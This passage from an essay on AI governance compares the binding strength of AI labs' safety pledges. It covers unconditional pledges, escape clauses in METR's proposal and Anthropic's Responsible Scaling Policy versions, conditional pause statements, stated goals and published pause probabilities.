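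| Conditional pledge | The lab will pause once rivals verifiably do | Nothing before then, a lot afterward | Whoever does the verifying |
| Stated goal | What the lab is trying to do | Some embarrassment | The lab, if it grades itself |
| Forecast with a probability | How likely the lab thinks it is to pause | A worse forecasting record | Anyone, once the outcome is known |

If its maker can't easily rewrite it, an unconditional pledge gives rivals and legislators the most information and leaves the least room for correction. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* quotes a company spokesperson who denied that the RSP "can be updated at any time," since Anthropic had a defined process for changing it. Karnofsky pointed out that version 3.0 had taken about a year. The process slowed the change, but Anthropic's own leaders ran it.

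An escape clause states in advance when the pledge lapses. METR proposed one in its first post on RSPs. A company could keep building stronger models if it believed that the risk from other developers was "unacceptably high" and had exhausted other ways of preventing it, including intensive advocacy for regulation. The company would have to tell its employees, its board and governments that it was using the clause and that its own work was "no longer safe."

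The first version of Anthropic's policy had a narrow exception for an "extreme emergency." Williams and Freund quote its example, in which "a clearly bad actor is scaling in so reckless a manner" that it will probably cause an imminent global catastrophe if not stopped, and AI would help stop it.

The second version was much broader. According to the text Mowshowitz quotes, it applied if any leading developer passed, or was about to pass, one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards and so posed a serious risk to the world. Anthropic might then lower its own safeguards because "the incremental risk from Anthropic would be small," but it would have to acknowledge the overall risk from AI, including its own models, and invest significantly in making the case for regulation to the US government.

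An excuse weakens a commitment least when it rests on a fact that audiences can check and the speaker can't bring about. A rival's recklessness is mostly outside Anthropic's control but hard to check. Karnofsky wrote that even Anthropic finds it very hard to know how good its rivals' safeguards are, or what their unreleased models can do. Both versions of the policy also left that judgment to Anthropic.

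METR's clause partly makes up for this by making the excuse unpleasant to use. A company that calls its own work unsafe may frighten customers and invite regulation, so it has reason not to say so lightly. Karnofsky came to think that the evidence of danger would be less clear than the clause assumed. He expected that if a company used the clause in today's conditions, nobody would be alarmed, and other labs would conclude that they could scrap their commitments whenever they became inconvenient. Williams and Freund also warned that a company relying on such a clause would be tempted to argue that it was adding little to the risk even when it was adding a lot.

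A pledge with an escape clause that any one rival can trigger also binds less often as the industry grows. If each rival has an independent 70% chance of adopting equivalent safeguards, the pledge binds 70% of the time with one rival but only 17% of the time with five.

A pledge with an escape clause binds a lab until someone shows that a rival is not matching it, while a conditional pledge binds only once someone shows that rivals are matching it. If nobody can tell what the rivals are doing, a lab with an escape clause should keep its pledge, but a lab with a conditional pledge is not yet bound.

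AI Lab Watch recommended conditional pledges for measures that would be costly and ineffective for one lab to take alone. It said a lab should commit to acting if assured that all the other leading labs will too, and should explain how it could get that assurance.

In 2026 Anthropic published a conditional statement about slowing down AI development. It said that if systems existed for verifying that developers around the world had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause," provided that others at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. It promised to do research on such systems and said that a credible pause would have to specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates. It also warned that a training run is far easier to hide than a missile silo.

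The statement requires nothing of Anthropic until someone builds the verification systems, and its wording is closer to a forecast than a promise. The research is more informative, because Anthropic has to pay for it now. If verification existed, a conditional pledge could be quite strong, since a lab that kept going after the others had visibly stopped would have no excuse. The pledge would still need rivals who preferred stopping together to racing, and Karnofsky doubted that all of them did.

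A stated goal binds an organization much less than a hard commitment. Anthropic says that missing the goals in its Frontier Safety Roadmap would "reflect poorly" on it, but that they are not hard commitments. Karnofsky expected public embarrassment, annoyed managers and performance reviews to give staff a strong incentive to meet the goals, though a weaker one than the threat of a pause. When writing the goals, the company asked when it might regret each one, which should make later retreats rarer. Mowshowitz thought that such goals make a company more likely to act, but do little to constrain one that has decided not to.

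A lab could instead publish the probability that it will pause in given circumstances. It could lower its estimate from 60% to 40% and then to 10% as conditions changed, warning rivals and legislators each time without breaking a promise. The estimates wouldn't bind the lab, but people would stop believing them if it often gave a 90% chance of pausing and then didn't pause.

Evan Hubinger made a forecast of this kind based on Anthropic's old policy, predicting a substantial chance that the company's commitments would at some point force it to pause. Habryka set up a prediction market on the question, and Mowshowitz reported that by April 2026 the market probability was about 0%. According to Habryka, the market's rules made no exception for Anthropic changing its policy, so the company could not alter the question by revising its pledge.
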